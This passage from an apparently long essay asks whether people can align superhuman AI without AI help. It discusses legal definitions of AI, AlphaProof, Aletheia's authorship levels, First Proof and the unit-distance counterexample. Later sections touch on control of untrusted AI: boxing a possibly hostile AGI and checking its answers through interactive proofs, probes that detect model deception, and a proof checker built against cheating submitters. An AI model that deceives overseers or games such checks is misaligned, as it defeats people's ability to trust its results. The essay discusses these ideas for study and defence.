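- Simple prediction, such as taking last week's average temperature as a forecast for tomorrow.

The chess program is hard to reconcile with the list of AI techniques because, like many provers, it searches and applies encoded knowledge. The Commission describes heuristics as ways of finding approximate solutions, whereas a SAT solver's answers are exact. Perhaps that keeps solvers within the definition, but exactness is a strange reason for calling a program AI. The Logic Theorist, the first AI program, is a borderline case under European law because it was a deductive engine that used rules of thumb.

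The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that an optimisation system does no more than basic data processing. This criterion comes close to writing the AI effect into law. The method that most SAT solvers use dates from the 1990s, so a lawyer who could present a solver as an optimisation system would have a good argument that it isn't AI.

The exclusion for optimisation aids produces another odd result. Somebody could train a neural network to choose which variable a SAT solver should branch on next. The Commission says learned search strategies can fall outside the definition when they only make an established method faster. On that reading, the solver could count as AI because it deduces, while the neural network that guides it would not, which is the opposite of how most people would classify them.

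A theorem prover probably falls within the definition, and a SAT solver may or may not. Lean's kernel, which only checks proofs against fixed rules, probably falls outside it. The Commission declines to give a complete list and wants regulators to judge each system by its features. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticized the February draft in a statement titled *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

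This vagueness may do the EU very little harm. The definition determines only which systems the Act could apply to, and the Commission points out that the vast majority of those have no obligations under it. But the outcome of the dispute about unaided alignment depends on which tools count as AI, so under too broad a definition, every proof that used a SAT solver would become evidence that people need AI.

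### What drafts of a ban would cover

People who want to ban superintelligence also have to draw a line, because they want to stop AI from doing AI research without outlawing ordinary software.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They define AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. A SAT solver would probably qualify. They admit the definition is "possibly too broad" and say it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. They left it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage developers to pursue superintelligence by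 other methods that were still legal.

The treaty would prohibit much less than this definition covers. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and an international body would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²². It would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues also want to be able to restrict "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"), the tradition of hand-written reasoning programs that includes theorem provers, if it ever seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The theorist could still use her solver, Lean and an existing chatbot, so the treaty doesn't separate aided work from unaided work.

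The campaign group ControlAI takes a different approach. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that would prohibit AIs from improving other AIs. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom, would make it a crime to pursue automated AI research and development. The bill defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways "not fully specified in advance by its developers". Research counts as automated only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it determines or materially influences the research's aims, agenda, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

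The MP Alex Sobel took a bill of that name to Parliament in September 2026, but the government will not support it, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced an American bill in the same month. The news site MeriTalk reports that it would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence and could overthrow human control. That definition depends on how powerful a system is, and none of the seven tools is powerful enough to meet it, so they all fall on the same side of the line.

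Three properties suggested in the other drafts might separate AI from the rest of the theorist's software: learning its behaviour instead of getting it from programmers, being general instead of built for one application, and acting by itself instead of answering questions.

### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is hard to place on any of these scales. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. More recent systems can do harder mathematics, but AlphaProof is a good test case because its learned parts are easy to tell from its programmed ones.

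AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a Lean tactic. AlphaProof wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. Suppose the task is to prove that for every number n there is a larger prime. One good first move is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n!. It also divides n! + 1, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. The rest of the proof is routine, but there are infinitely many possible first moves, and most are useless.

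A neural network with three billion parameters reads the current position and produces a list of promising tactics, along with an estimate of how many more steps the proof will need. A human-written search program then tries the tactics in Lean and spends most of its time on the branches with the lowest estimates. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

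Hubert and colleagues first trained the network to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Lean's library. There were far too few practice problems in Lean's language, so the team used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. Translation errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof or a disproof, the network trained on it.

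This practice made a large difference. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with only 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

When AlphaProof cannot solve a problem this way, it attempts variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and updates its network as it goes. It did this for two to three days on each of the three problems it solved from the 2024 Olympiad. Only five human contestants had solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program that solved the geometry problem, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

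AlphaProof also had help. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. For problems that required finding an answer before proving it correct, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Now suppose that our theorist states the difficult step of her off-switch proof in Lean, gives it to AlphaProof and comes back two days later to find a proof that Lean accepts. Whether she had AI help depends on which property we use. At first sight, the properties sort the tools like this:

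| Tool | Learned? | General? | Acts by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra system | No | No | No |
| SAT solver | No | No | No |
| Automated theorem prover | No | No | No |
| Proof assistant | No | No | No |
| Narrow model | Yes | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Partly | Probably not | Within one proof |

### Learned or programmed

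If AI means tools with learned behaviour, the line falls between proof assistants and narrow models. This matches most people's judgement that the theorist had AI help when a chatbot suggested her strategy, but not when she used only the solver and Lean.

It also lets defenders of strict necessity answer the puzzle about clerks who do a program's work by hand. Clerks imitating a SAT solver follow a method that people devised, whereas clerks imitating a language model follow one that came out of training. Scher and colleagues stress that training sets billions or trillions of numbers, and that how those numbers produce a model's behaviour is effectively opaque to people.

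However, some learning is too simple to matter. A computer that fits a straight line to twenty measurements has learned the line from data, but it would be silly to say that a theorist who used the line had AI help. The EU's guidelines don't count linear regression as AI. We could exempt all small models, but then we'd have to decide how large a model can be before it counts as AI.

The rule also doesn't account for what a tool contributed. In the Equational Theories Project, provers such as Vampire could supply every direct proof the project needed, while the small neural network only guessed answers. The rule counts the network, but not Vampire, as AI help, even though losing Vampire would have hurt the project far more.

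In AlphaProof, people programmed the search and Lean's kernel, and training produced the network. Counting any system with a learned part as AI seems right for AlphaProof, because extra search could not replace what the network learned. But it seems wrong for a SAT solver with a learned rule for choosing variables, if the rule only makes the solver finish in one night instead of two. The theorist would get the same answer and could check it in the same way.

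A better test might be whether the system would have succeeded without the learned part. The answer can differ between problems, even for the same system, so we could no longer decide what counts as AI assistance from a list of tools.

ControlAI's definition can be read in two ways when applied to a SAT solver, whose programmers write every rule it follows but cannot foresee which clauses it will learn. The solver isn't AI if "specified" means "written down", but it might be if the word means "foreseen", and so might a great deal of other software. The first reading is more sensible, and it again puts the line between learned and programmed software.

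### Narrow or general

If generality is what matters, work done with narrow models counts as unaided, as work done with programmed tools does. This has some appeal, because alignment researchers have to choose problems, invent concepts and judge whether a formal result applies to real systems. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't take over that work, but a language model might. The MIRI treaty makes a related distinction, exempting work on specific applications because it doesn't bring general superintelligence closer.

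But it is unclear how to measure generality. People use SAT solvers to schedule sports leagues and to find faults in computer chips, and a solver will accept any problem that somebody can encode as a formula. AlphaProof only proves and disproves statements, but the statements can be about anything Lean can express. With the most computing power that Hubert and colleagues tried, it proved about 76% of past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics. They also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to create new ones. By that standard AlphaProof is narrow, but it owes much of its skill to Gemini, a general model that wrote its practice problems.

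We also can't use the size of a training run as a stand-in for generality. AlphaProof's main phase of practice took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on one of Google's AI chips. Google rates the chip at roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. Chips seldom run at full speed, but even a sixth of that total would exceed the MIRI treaty's limit. A tool that only proves theorems could therefore need one of the treaty's exemptions for safe applications before anyone was allowed to train it.

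A more serious problem is that a narrow model could specialise in alignment. Suppose a company trained a system that could do alignment theory brilliantly and nothing else. If it solved alignment, nobody would say that people had aligned superhuman AI unaided, so the range of subjects a tool can handle does not matter in this dispute.

The rule would also count some unaided work as assisted. If the theorist has a language model correct the spelling in her finished paper, she has used a general system, but the model contributed nothing to her proof.

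### Answering or acting by itself

The last rule would count only research agents as AI help. ControlAI has good reason to single out autonomy, because an AI that sets its own research agenda may be dangerous in a way that a chatbot is not. But a tool's danger is not a measure of how much it contributes.

Suppose the theorist asks a language model what to prove next, how to define her terms and which strategy to use. She considers each suggestion and accepts it. The model influences her aims and methods, but it lacks material autonomy because she approves them at each stage. If we defined AI help by ControlAI's test, she would count as working unaided, even though every idea in the proof came from the model.

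Running for a long time without supervision doesn't make a program a researcher either. EQP worked on the Robbins problem for days without anyone approving its steps, but we hesitate to call it autonomous because McCune had fixed both its goal and its rules. AlphaProof has more freedom. It practises on problems that nobody set by hand and changes its own network for days at a time, but it cannot reject the theorem it received as uninteresting and prove a different one. It therefore chooses some of its methods but none of its aims, and under ControlAI's wording, influence over either would be enough.

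Autonomy also depends on how people use a tool. At the Zuse guide's Level 3, a coding agent waits for the researcher after every task, and at Level 4 it moves on to the next experiment by itself. The same agent can do both, because the levels differ mainly in the instructions it gets. So a list of the programs somebody used wouldn't show whether any of them had acted by itself.

### Emulated and enhanced people

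So far we have assumed that we know who counts as a person. Carlsmith discusses two possibilities that make this less certain. The first is whole-brain emulation, in which a computer would reproduce the structure of someone's brain closely enough to preserve her abilities and motives. The second is enhancement, in which biological changes or brain-computer interfaces would give people better minds than anyone has now. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but both ideas feature in serious plans for alignment. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to favour a global pause on AI, followed by an effort to enhance human researchers.

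An emulation would be AI by all three properties. Its abilities would come from evolution and a lifetime of learning rather than from programming, and it could think about any subject and act by itself. Most of the legal definitions would also cover it. It would be an AI system under ControlAI's bill because it could adapt its behaviour in ways its developers never specified, and under the MIRI treaty because it would be a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition.

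Scher and colleagues list connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, among the fields their treaty might later restrict. Researchers would probably need such maps to emulate a brain. The treaty would restrict the field only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and biological enhancement could go ahead regardless. Still, MIRI's proposed treaty could block one version of the plan that MIRI's leaders favour.

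Carlsmith classifies emulations as enhanced human labour rather than AI labour, largely because an emulation would inherit human motives, which might make it easier to trust than an AI. Some people doubt that a mind would keep those motives if it became far more intelligent. Either way, motives matter to whether we should rely on a researcher's work, but much less to whether the work is human, since a dishonest mathematician's proof is still a human proof.

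Suppose an emulation of the theorist thinks a hundred times as fast as she does, so that it could do a century of her work in a year. If it is no cleverer than she is, the extra speed matters only for practical necessity, though it could be decisive there. Counting the emulation's work as hers makes B, the amount of work people can do before superhuman AI arrives, far larger, and a thousand copies would make it larger still, whereas counting it as AI labour leaves B unchanged. Carlsmith also mentions that a narrow "scientist AI" might help people develop emulation, in which case the copies would themselves be a product of AI assistance.

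Enhanced people raise a difficulty for strict necessity. An enhanced person much more intelligent than anyone alive might find a solution that present-day people never would. This would refute the claim that no human mind can align superhuman AI without AI help, but not the narrower claim that present-day human minds cannot. Defenders of strict necessity rarely say which claim they mean.

Brain-computer interfaces make the boundary more gradual. One kind might only let the theorist type by thinking, while another might put a language model's suggestions straight into her thoughts. The second kind gives her the same help she got from a chat window, but there may no longer be a separate tool to put on a list.

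Sorting tools by whether they were learned or programmed gives more sensible results than the other two properties do, but it would still put the theorist's emulation in the same category as a chatbot. If the emulation finished her proof, many people would want to call the proof hers, because it would have come from her knowledge and way of thinking. They object to the chatbot's strategy because it didn't come from her knowledge or way of thinking.

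## Can the line be drawn by who supplied the ideas?

If what matters is whose thinking produced a result, we can ignore the type of software and ask which ideas came from people and which from AI. This contribution test gives the answers most people want about the theorist. It counts her as unaided when she used the solver and Lean, but not when a chatbot proposed her strategy. It also credits her with the proof completed by her emulation. In less clear cases, someone has to decide what counts as an idea and how much of a result people must contribute for it to be theirs.

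### How Google DeepMind classed its own papers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, made one of the most detailed attempts to decide this. They built Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google's Gemini model. One part of it writes a solution, another looks for mistakes and a third revises, until the checking part accepts the solution or the agent runs out of attempts. Unlike AlphaProof, it works in ordinary mathematical prose. The team proposed three levels for describing who did the mathematics in a paper:

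- Level H, primarily human: people produce the core mathematical content. AI makes at most minor contributions, such as searching the literature, doing basic calculations or writing routine proofs that the human author could have supplied.
- Level C, collaboration: people and AI both contribute something essential.
- Level A, essentially autonomous: AI produces the core content without any essential human intervention, although people remain responsible for the final paper.

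A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates how significant the result is, whoever found it.

The team rated one full research paper Level A. It concerns eigenweights, certain constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some examples but did not know how to find all of them. Aletheia found a way, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the three did not know. People asked it about three families of cases, one after another, and wrote the final paper. People had also defined eigenweights and seen why they would be worth finding, but posing the question does not count as a contribution on this scale. That omission matters more for alignment than for arithmetic geometry, because finding the right question may be much of the difficulty in alignment.

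The paper on independent sets is harder to classify. An independent set is a selection of points in a network with no two directly connected. A square, for instance, has seven independent sets, which are the empty selection, each corner alone and the two diagonal pairs. Physicists use such selections to model gas molecules that repel their neighbours. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo first had a Gemini model prove an inequality that extended a known lower bound on the number of these sets. They then worked on a harder problem with two types of molecule, where molecules of different types do not repel each other. Aletheia gave them an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and they turned it into a rigorous proof. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found their own proofs.

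Feng and colleagues classify this paper as Level C and note that it reverses the usual division of labour, in which people choose the strategy and a model answers technical questions. Someone who cares only about ideas would give the AI more of the credit, while someone who thinks a result exists only once it is proved would give more to Lee and Seo. Level C doesn't require choosing between these views, which is reasonable for a label on a paper. The label indicates that people did not do all of the work, but not whether they did it unaided.

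Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a list of unsolved problems for testing AI. According to its *About FrontierMath*, it will mark a problem as solved by AI if the solution was "primarily AI-generated" and remove it from the list if the solution was mainly due to people. The rule has no middle category, and Lee and Seo's paper would be difficult to classify under it.

Two other papers show that the Aletheia levels don't measure contribution alone. In one, the human authors replaced their own proof of a result with a Gemini model's proof because they preferred the model's. In the other, some computer scientists needed a bound from number theory. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician on the Aletheia team, found one that was good enough, and several of his colleagues found variants of his argument. Aletheia then found a better bound than any of them had, and the paper used it. The team puts both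 papers at Level H because the AI's parts were minor and the human authors "could have supplied those parts themselves".

This reason is a claim about what people would have managed without AI, not about who supplied the parts. It is certainly true of the first paper, whose authors already had a proof. In the second, people had found a bound that was good enough, but nobody had found the sharper one that Aletheia supplied.

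### Help that is small but indispensable

Feng and colleagues make the opposite choice when AI only inspires a result. Sometimes an exchange with an AI leads mathematicians to a key idea or reference, but the AI contributes no mathematics itself. The team would class such a result as Level H, even if the research might not have happened without the AI.

Suppose the theorist asks a chatbot for a strategy and gets a bad one. While working out why it fails, she notices that she has been treating the agent's beliefs and actions as separate problems, and that the proof becomes easy if she treats them together. The chatbot never mentioned this, so the idea is hers. If a colleague had made the same bad suggestion, she would thank him in a footnote at most. But without that suggestion, she might not have noticed the easier proof for years.

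The ruling seems right for giving credit, since mathematicians don't share authorship with everyone whose question set them thinking. But the necessity claim is about whether people can do without AI, and a contribution too small to deserve credit can still determine whether they succeed. Suppose a piece of alignment theory requires forty years of unaided work and people have fifteen. A conversation with an AI prompts someone to see a shortcut, which leaves ten years of work, and people do all of it. Under the contribution test, they succeeded unaided because they supplied every idea. But they needed AI, because without the conversation they would have run out of time.

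A rival test is whether these people would have reached the result without the tool, and how long they would have taken. This applies the necessity claim to a single result, and it doesn't matter who supplied the ideas. If they would have reached the result before the deadline, the tool was a convenience. If they would have reached it too late, they had a practical need for the tool, and if they would never have reached it, they had a strict need.

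The two tests often disagree:

| Case | Who supplied the main ideas? | Would people have got there without the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| The theorist uses a SAT solver and Lean | The theorist | Not in a lifetime, by that route |
| Heule settles the five-colour problem | Heule | Not in a lifetime, by that route |
| EQP settles the Robbins problem | Winker, then arguably EQP | Perhaps, but they had failed for decades |
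| AlphaProof proves the theorist's difficult step | AlphaProof for that step | Depends on the step |
| A chatbot suggests a strategy that an expert would soon have found | The chatbot | Yes, perhaps a day later |
| A chatbot suggests the same strategy to a beginner | The chatbot | Perhaps never |
| A chatbot's bad suggestion leads the theorist to a good idea | The theorist | Perhaps not for years |

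The theorist's proof is impossible without the solver, even though the solver supplies no ideas. The chatbot gives the expert her central idea, but she would have had it herself by the next evening. If we want to know whether people need AI, it would be strange to count the chatbot's help against them and ignore the solver's just because only the chatbot supplied an idea.

But the second test can't draw the line by itself either. It shows that the theorist needed her solver, but not whether needing a solver amounts to needing AI. By the same test, she also needed electricity and the library where she learned logic. Before asking what people could do without AI, we have to decide which things to take away, and the contribution test is one proposed way to do that.

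The contribution test depends on what counts as an idea. People had programmed every rule that EQP followed, but EQP found the proof that Robbins and Tarski had missed. If that proof contains an idea, a hand-written prover from 1996 gave mathematicians the kind of help that we would call AI assistance if it came from a chatbot. We could avoid this conclusion by requiring that an idea be something a person can grasp and use on other problems. Under that definition, the chatbot's strategy contains an idea, but Heule's two-petabyte certificate does not. EQP's proof remains a borderline case, since people can follow its equations without necessarily learning a method from them.

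### The same help for experts and beginners

The table has separate rows for the expert and the beginner because the second test is about particular people. In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026) describe how much this matters in practice. They helped run the 2026 summer programme at the University of Minnesota Duluth, where undergraduates each spend nine weeks on an open problem, mostly in combinatorics. They advised students to think hard about a difficulty, perhaps for about a day, before asking AI for help. They found that a beginner could spend a week checking an AI-generated proof before finding a gap that an expert would spot quickly.

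A month before the Duluth programme, the organisers gave ChatGPT 5.4 Pro twenty open problems that they were considering for students. It settled eight, with little prompting beyond being told to keep trying. By the contribution test, those solutions belong entirely to AI. But in a typical year almost every Duluth student gets at least one publishable paper from a problem like these, so students would probably have solved some of the eight over the summer. The organisers dropped the problems on which ChatGPT had made substantial progress, so nobody found out whether students would have solved them.

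AI can also do harm. Defant and colleagues report that some students gave up too early because an AI had judged their problem difficult, while others succeeded in directions that AI had called unpromising. The contribution test misses this discouragement because it adds nothing to a proof, but the second test counts it as negative help because the students would have done better without the tool.

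The second test is usually hard to apply because nobody can rerun history. The Aletheia team ran a limited version of the experiment by giving the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, an earlier system running on the same underlying model, to see which results depended on Aletheia in particular. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered in a larger trial. It failed on the eigenweights and on the harder of Lee and Seo's two problems. This comparison shows when one AI system could replace another. To find out whether people needed AI at all, one would have to see whether they could eventually get the results without either system.

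### First Proof asks the question in reverse

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set out to test whether AI could solve research problems without people. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), presented ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved all ten, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet. Kolda, who contributed one of the questions, says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that solving such problems would normally require at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge.

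Abouzaid and colleagues apply the contribution test in reverse, to human help for an AI. They count a question as answered by an AI if it produces a rigorous proof autonomously, without relying on "human input for any mathematical idea or content" or on help in isolating the core of the problem. People had still chosen the questions and developed the concepts needed to state them. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the last and best-specified stage of research, and that most of the important work comes earlier.

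Nobody needed AI for any of the ten problems under the second test, since people had solved them all. So even if an AI does all the mathematics in a solution, that does not show that anyone needed it. For the later round of First Proof, the organisers asked contributors to estimate how difficult their problems were, for example by how long they had taken to solve. Such estimates are useful because they record what people did without AI, rather than what they might have done.

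Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, found the rule less clear than it looks. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI responds by making its proof more rigorous. They thought the result could still count as autonomous if everyone could read the exchange and agreed that the reviewer had supplied no mathematics. But at this level, only an expert would know which points to ask about, so an expert would still be involved.

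They also asked whether people may pick the best of several attempts. The rule did not seem to forbid it, but they thought it could give an AI system a huge advantage that had little to do with its ability. They allowed no human intervention while Aletheia was producing its solutions, but they ran two versions of it and chose a preferred solution for each problem, a choice they admit drew on their own expertise. By the majority opinion of the experts they consulted, the preferred solutions were correct for six of the ten problems, though two of the seven experts disagreed on one of the six. One version alone had solved four and the other five, so choosing between them raised the score without adding any mathematics to the proofs.

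In the reversed case, the theorist thinks of ten strategies, an AI ranks them, and she follows the top one. She supplied every idea, but the AI may have saved her nine years of work on strategies that would have failed. If choosing among attempts doesn't count as a contribution, she worked unaided. That conclusion is hard to accept in alignment research, where Wentworth expects the main bottleneck to be telling real progress from "slop". The contribution test should therefore also count judgments about which ideas are worth pursuing.

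The Aletheia levels and the First Proof rule also treat hints differently. Under the levels, a result can still count as primarily human when AI led the mathematician to the key idea. The First Proof rule doesn't let people help an AI find the core of a problem. Judging people by the lenient standard and AI by the strict one would overstate how much people do alone and understate how much AI does alone.

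Some human help would pass even the strict rule. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on problems that Erdős had left open. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that the model made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer wasn't known, so they learned to make it treat the problem as easier than it was. Their prompting contained no mathematics, but the model may not have solved the problems without it. The inspiration ruling also concerns help that supplies no ideas but may be necessary, although here a person did the prompting.

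First Proof also lets AI systems use the published literature, which people wrote. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten new problems that the organisers themselves gave to four AI systems, without interacting further once a system had started. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions followed his wording almost line by line without citing him. The organisers complained about the missing citation, but still counted the solutions as the systems' own work. In effect, First Proof counts only input during the attempt as "human input", and anyone may use ideas that people have already published.

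The exemption seems fair because mathematicians treat each other's published work the same way. But if it were applied in reverse, people could use anything that AI has already published and still count as unaided.

### The unit-distance problem

That exemption became important in May 2026, when OpenAI announced its model's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its scale carefully. In a grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edges has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 4² + 3². If we shrink the grid by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n unit pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, so the number of unit pairs grows slightly faster than n.

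Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. For any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of unit pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two of the n points have at most two others at distance 1 from both, which implies that there are at most about n^(3/2) unit pairs. Later mathematicians lowered this limit to about n^(4/3), but that is still far above the grid's count, which left room for the conjecture to be false.

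The model's construction beats some fixed exponent above 1 for arbitrarily large n, so the conjecture is false. Quanta Magazine reports that the construction used tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians credit the result to the model in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which accompanied the announcement and presents a shorter, somewhat more general version of the model's proof. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the model's result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. The Aletheia team had reserved level 3 on its scale of significance, one below the top, for major advances of the kind that appear in the *Annals* and four other journals. A few months before the announcement, the team had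 written that no autonomous result it knew of came close to that level.

Mathematicians soon built on this work. Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) gave a definite exponent, showing that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^1.014 unit pairs. His method involves choosing several whole numbers, and better choices give a larger exponent. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem for ordinary software, and reports that a researcher named Tseng had independently reached 1.03158935, with data and code for checking the figure by machine. Four mathematicians, including Sawin, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that for any finite set of numbers, either the sums of its members or their products must take many different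 values. They found sets of real numbers for which both take fewer values than conjectured. The conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

Under the contribution test, the original counterexample is clearly the AI's. Credit for the later work depends on whether we judge the improvement alone or the whole theorem. Sawin supplied the ideas that produced the exponent, so the improvement is his, but the theorem as a whole is a collaboration because the construction he improved came from the model. The Aletheia team took a similar view of a comparable case. Aletheia solved one of Erdős's problems, people generalised the solution with some suggestions from a Gemini model, and the team classified the resulting paper as Level C.

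The work on sums and products is further from the model's contribution. The model's output did not address that conjecture, and four people saw how to use related techniques on it. Under the contribution test, the result would probably count as primarily human, just as we don't credit the inventor of a method with everything that others prove with it. By contrast, Wouter van Doorn, who writes papers on Erdős's problems outside his day job, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because the ideas were not his, even though he simplifies and generalises what ChatGPT gives him.

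The second test gives the same result for all the later work. Without the model, Sawin would have had no construction to improve in May 2026, and the four mathematicians would not have had its example to follow. It is harder to say whether people would eventually have found the counterexample themselves. They had not found it in eighty years, but most of them believed the conjecture, so they may have spent little of that time looking. The proof was not beyond them either, since nine mathematicians could digest and shorten it. The case shows at most that people needed AI in practice, and only if they needed the answer soon.

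Evidence of this kind will become harder to find. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI solves them. If other mathematicians do the same, the fact that only AI has solved a problem will be weak evidence of whether people could have solved it.

We can make the second test more lenient by choosing a later starting point. Sawin needed AI if we start from the literature of 19 May 2026, but he may not have needed it if we start from that of 21 May, because the construction was public by then. The same choice affects the necessity claim. Suppose an AI publishes an idea that removes most of the work from a theory-first route, and people then finish it without using AI again. This would show that people could align AI without further AI help, but not that they could have done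 so without the AI's idea.

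## Does help count if people can check every result?

People don't have to trust an AI helper if they can check its results. If a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can multiply the numbers yourself, so it doesn't matter whether he's honest. Without such checks, using AI to align AI looks circular. If the helper isn't aligned, people can't rely on what it tells them, and if it is, they must already have done some of the work they wanted help with.

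We could therefore say that people had AI help only if they had to trust an AI. On this checkability test, a result counts as unaided if people can confirm it by simple means, without trusting the competence or motives of the system that produced it. Nobody needs to have aligned that system first, so using such results isn't circular.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposed something like this for AI that may be hostile. People would shut the AI in a "box", give it mathematically specified problems and have it defend its answers through interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a person of limited ability questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust. Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The person secretly picks one network, shuffles its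 labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they don't, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. She can therefore become nearly certain of the answer without being able to work it out herself. In principle, people could use interactive proofs for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

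Max von Hippel, who co-founded a start-up that translates informal claims into formal ones, applies the same principle to software in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. An AI would write a program and a proof that the program has no security holes or unintended behaviour, and a proof assistant would check whether the proof is valid. He concedes that this method covers only what people can prove or disprove. It would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

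### Large models that pass and small ones that fail

The checkability test treats a Lean proof by the most powerful language model the same as Heule's certificate for the five-colour problem, because a small checker can verify both. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the system that produced the proof was trained or programmed, or whether it was narrow or general.

Even a much smaller program can produce results that people can't check. Alignment researchers sometimes train a probe, a classifier that uses the numbers inside a running language model to detect, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers can test it where they know the answer, such as when they have told the model to lie, but they want to use it where they don't know the answer and so can't check its output. Bowkis and colleagues class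 probes as proxies for alignment, and people have to judge how relevant a proxy is, so relying on a probe means trusting that judgement as well as the probe.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős's problems, built a benchmark that shows how little trust a formal proof requires. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, each stated in Lean. An AI system has to prove the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator keeps a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes when the kernel rechecks it from the beginning. Comparator's designers assumed that the submitter might try to cheat. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which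 it runs, but not the AI.

People who accept only proofs checked in Lean lose some of what the AI can do. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. Low scores are expected because the problems are very hard, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks.

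The test also implies that if a checkable proof exists, nobody strictly needs AI to find it. A Lean proof is a finite string of symbols, so people with unlimited time could check every such string in order of length until they reached the proof. Defenders of strict necessity must therefore have in mind help that people can't check, or help in deciding what to prove.

Needing AI in practice is different from needing AI that people have already aligned. People might be unable to finish aligning AI in time without AI help, yet able to do so using only help that they can check.

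This test is a poor guide to what most people mean by "unaided". It counts the theorist as unaided even when a chatbot suggested her strategy, because she checked it herself. For the same reason, it counts as unaided the nine mathematicians who digested OpenAI's counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture. The test shows that they didn't have to take the model's word for anything, but not whether they could have done without the model.

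### The Erdős trial

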